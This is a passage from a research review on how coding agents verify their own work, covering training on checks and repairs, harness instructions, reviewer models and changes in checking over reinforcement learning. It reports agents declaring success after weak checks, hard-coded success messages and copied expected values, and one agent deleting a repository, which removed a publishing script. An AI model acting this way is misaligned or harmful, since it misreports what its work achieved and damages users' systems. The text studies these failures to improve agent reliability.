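On TerminalBench, training on checks and repairs added 9.74 to 16.85 points, while training on whole runs added 1.12 to 8.61. On SWE-bench Verified, the student models faced a different kind of task in a different harness. Whole-run training lowered their scores there by 6 to 26 points, while training on checks and repairs changed them by between −2.2 and +4.3 points. The drop after whole-run training may have little to do with checking, since copying whole runs also teaches a model how to explore, edit and format its commands.

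Luo and colleagues also separated the accuracy of first candidates from the net gain after them. The first column below comes from subtracting that gain from the final accuracy:

| Average of the three students | First candidates that are right | Net gain afterwards | Final work that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.4% | 19.7 points | 37.1% |
| Trained on whole runs | 18.7% | 24.0 points | 42.7% |
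| Trained on checks and repairs | 22.8% | 27.0 points | 49.8% |

Whole-run training improved what students achieved after the first candidate by about 4 points, so imitating successful runs does not seem to make checking and repair worse overall, at least on tasks like those in training. The new method improved this by another 3 points. But more than half of its 7-point overall lead came from better first candidates, even though it never trained students to imitate how a candidate was written. Luo and colleagues suggest that learning to check may also influence earlier decisions.

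### Who wrote the candidate

The two methods differ in whose mistakes the teacher checks, but also in other ways. The new method includes the temporary instruction, and only whole-run training has the student imitate the first candidate. To isolate the effect of which model wrote the candidate, Luo and colleagues also trained the 9B student on four training sets built from the same tasks. A different model wrote the candidates in each set. GLM-5.2 did all the checking and repair, and the student imitated only that part.

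| Author of the candidates | TerminalBench tasks solved | Standard deviation over three evaluation runs |
|---|---|---|
| The 9B student itself | 33.3% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.5% | 4.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 31.8% | 5.1 points |
| The teacher, GLM-5.2 | 29.2% | 2.4 points |

The student did best when it trained on its own candidates, scoring 4.1 points higher, or about four of the 89 tasks, than when it trained on the set with the teacher's candidates. This difference is suggestive but not conclusive, especially since the repeated runs measure variation in evaluation, not training. The difference is also about half of the 8.6-point gap between the two methods for this student, so the instruction or the choice of what to imitate may explain much of the rest.

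These results support the argument that a student learns less from checks of mistakes it did not make. They give less support to the idea that keeping only successful runs teaches perfunctory checking, because both methods did this and both improved the students' work after the first candidate.

The experiment measured task success but not how often each weak check occurred, so the trained students may have run better checks, repaired more of the faults they found, or both. On tasks that all three versions of a student solved, the version trained on checks and repairs made 1.5% to 17.1% fewer terminal calls than the student did before training, but wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text.

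### Telling agents to run the product

Instructions are easier to change than training. Chen and colleagues' prompts changed whether agents wrote test files but had little effect on how many tasks they solved. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* instead told agents how to check. Its main instruction includes the line "Run what you changed the way it really gets used" and a warning that re-reading code without spotting a fault is not evidence.

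The researchers compared 17 designs with a baseline that had no such message. Seven models attempted about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, three times per design. The baseline solved about 55% and 71% of the tasks. The table gives the average change in percentage points, as a range where there were several versions:

| Design | Versions | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
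|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the harness's standing instructions | 1 | +3.3 | +3.9 |
| Same instruction in the user's request | 1 | +1.2 | −1.1 |
| Reminders to run the work after edits | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| At the end, a request to re-read the changes | 1 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| At the end, a request to run the work | 4 | +2.6 to +4.8 | −0.5 to +4.1 |
| At the end, a message that the task is not complete | 3 | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 |
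| Review by a separate model | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

Asking agents to run their work helped less than one might expect. Agents given one version of that request scored 1.9 points higher on Terminal-Bench and 1.0 point lower on SWE-bench than agents given the request to re-read, which was delivered in the same way. Chance could easily explain differences that small.

Reminders made agents check their work much more often. In the Terminal-Bench baseline, agents followed only 6% to 14% of their file-editing turns with a recognizable check before the next edit. When reminders came as user messages after edits, agents ran a check within two turns 58% to 72% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two measures use different windows. Yet these reminders raised scores by 5.4 points on Terminal-Bench and not at all on SWE-bench. Many of the extra checks probably could not reveal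 the remaining faults.

Kimi-K2.7-Code ran one such check. The agent had to stop lines in a typeset document from running past the margin, and could replace words only with listed synonyms. After a reminder, it compiled the document, found no warnings about long lines and finished. The grader rejected the work because some replacements weren't on the list, which compiling could not reveal. In the baseline run, without a reminder, the same model had written an assertion that every replacement came from the list, and its work passed.

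The instruction can also lead to a better check. MiniMax-M2.5 had to save a network's connections to a file. In the baseline, it looked at the files and counted their rows, but missed that the connections pointed the wrong way. With the initial instruction, it went back to the requirement and corrected the direction.

But running the product can damage it. In another task, Qwen3.7-Max deleted a repository to prepare for a further test, and the deletion also removed the script that published new versions. It rebuilt the repository but failed the task, which it had passed in the baseline.

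### False rejections and real reviews

The harness sent a message that the task was not complete, whether or not the work was right, and included no technical information. On Terminal-Bench, agents that received it as a user message changed files in 86% to 96% of runs and took a median of 12 to 19 more steps, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 6 after a request to re-read the changes. Average accuracy rose even though the message must often have been false.

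In *BOBA*, an outside message that arrived only after a real failure also led agents to find mistakes they had missed. Both results suggest that agents stop checking when they are still able to find more faults. Stopping was not necessarily a bad decision, since the rejection designs cost about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as the baseline. GLM-5.2 gained 9 to 14 points from them on SWE-bench but nothing on Terminal-Bench.

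Review by a separate model was cheaper, at 1.00 to 1.25 times the baseline cost. The reviewer, Qwen3.7-Plus, started without the agent's conversation, though in two versions it was given a record of it to read. It could run the work but was told not to change it. It was also told to distrust a pass that repeats the agent's own mistake and a pass on "a weaker check a wrong answer could also pass", which is close to the definition of a perfunctory check.

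Qwen3.7-Max's translation of a COBOL program into Python shows how a reviewer can help. The translation matched the original in all of the agent's tests. But when the reviewer tried a payment larger than the account balance, the Python program wrote a minus sign that COBOL would have left out, which made the record one character too long. The agent reproduced the fault, fixed it and passed the grader. In the baseline, the same model declared success after its own comparisons and failed.

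On SWE-bench, however, the reviews raised accuracy by about as much as the uninformative rejections did, so some of the benefit may come from sending the agent back to work, whatever the reviewer found. One model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, gained 13.8 to 20.7 points from review and accounts for 37% to 59% of the average improvement on this benchmark. The reviewers still have the advantage of lower cost, because they let an agent stop when they found nothing wrong.

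People also compared games, animations and other visual work without knowing which design had produced it. Initial instructions and reminders made the work slightly less popular than the baseline. Reviewed work won more comparisons than it lost, by 13 to 24 percentage points. Qwen3.8-Max accounts for much of this, with margins of 71 to 92 points, while the other six models average 4 to 13.

### Checking before and after training

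Several groups have counted how often agents check their work at different stages of training. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with an outcome reward, then searched 420 transcripts from the start of training and 420 from the end for particular actions. *CodeMidas* (2026), which also covers reinforcement learning, counts the different checking commands that agents run after their last edit. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model with an outcome reward and found that it ran fewer tests later in training.

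*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) compares a model before and after fine-tuning to imitate examples. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) follows a large model through reinforcement learning and then imitation.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Runs in which the agent rereads a file it edited | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Du and colleagues | Runs in which it runs the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% |
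| Du and colleagues | Runs in which it reproduces the failure before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| *CodeMidas* | Different checking commands after the last edit | 2.03 | 2.53 |
| *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* | Runs that reproduce the failure first, SWE-bench Verified | 94.4% | 92.1% |
| *K2-Horizon* | Share of turns spent on checks | 17.4% | 11.7% |

Training did not consistently increase or decrease the amount of checking. The two figures for reproducing the failure show that levels of checking are hard to compare across studies, so only the changes within each study mean much.

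Du and colleagues come closest to counting particular patterns. Rereading a file, usually the weakest of the three checks, increased the most during training. This fits the argument that reinforcement learning spreads low-effort habits, but agents also took 78% more turns by the end of training, which gave any action more chances to appear in a run. Running the test suite also had less room to increase. Rereading can be useful too, since it can reveal a bad edit.

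In Tang, Tao and colleagues' experiment, the agent ran fewer tests even though the harness offered a testing tool and reminded the agent to use it. A second model, whose job was to improve the harness, then changed the tool that prepares the final patch so that it automatically runs related tests and reports any failures. In a trial on training tasks, this raised the pass rate by 6.3%. If that gain is real, training had discouraged a check that was still useful. The agent's own tests may have been less useful than the automatic ones, in which case dropping them did little harm. The researchers trained each version only once and did not test whether the trial's gain could be due to chance.

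In *K2-Horizon*, agents checked less while their pass rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 37.8% to 70.2%. Their runs also shortened from 43.6 turns to 24.9, so checking turns per run fell from roughly 7.6 to 2.9. The K2 Team points out that checking less often doesn't necessarily mean checking less carefully. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 spent a similar share of their turns on checks, 10.4% and 11.8%, and passed more often in less than half as many turns.

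Training may work differently when the check is strong and the agent cannot avoid it. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a program verifies each submission. Agents improved most in how they responded to failed submissions. Earlier in training they sometimes gave up, but late in training they almost always revised their code and tried again. This does not show whether they would design good checks for themselves.

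*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* gives the most direct evidence that training can make a check more informative. It describes a verifier, a model that accepts or rejects repairs, which was trained with deliberately planted faults. The verifier accepted 76% to 80% of correct alternative repairs and rejected 74% to 91% of wrong ones, doing worse on repairs unlike those in its training. It was therefore about 3 to 9 times as likely to accept a correct repair as a wrong one. It rejected 12 percentage points more of the naturally occurring wrong repairs than a version trained by imitation did. With the same model writing the repairs, using the trained verifier raised the share of solved tasks from 31.9% to 36.5%.

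That result concerns a model trained to judge repairs. For agents checking their own work, no paper or system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) seems to report how often irrelevant tests, hard-coded success messages or copied expected values occur before and after training. *SWE-Trail* (2026) compares student models trained on different sets of transcripts. It records whether an executable check follows the last edit, even if the check fails, so a useless test counts the same as a good one. To measure how training affects the quality of checks, researchers could take the same model before and after training and use Xu and Wu's method of replaying its checks on the buggy, repaired and official versions of the code.
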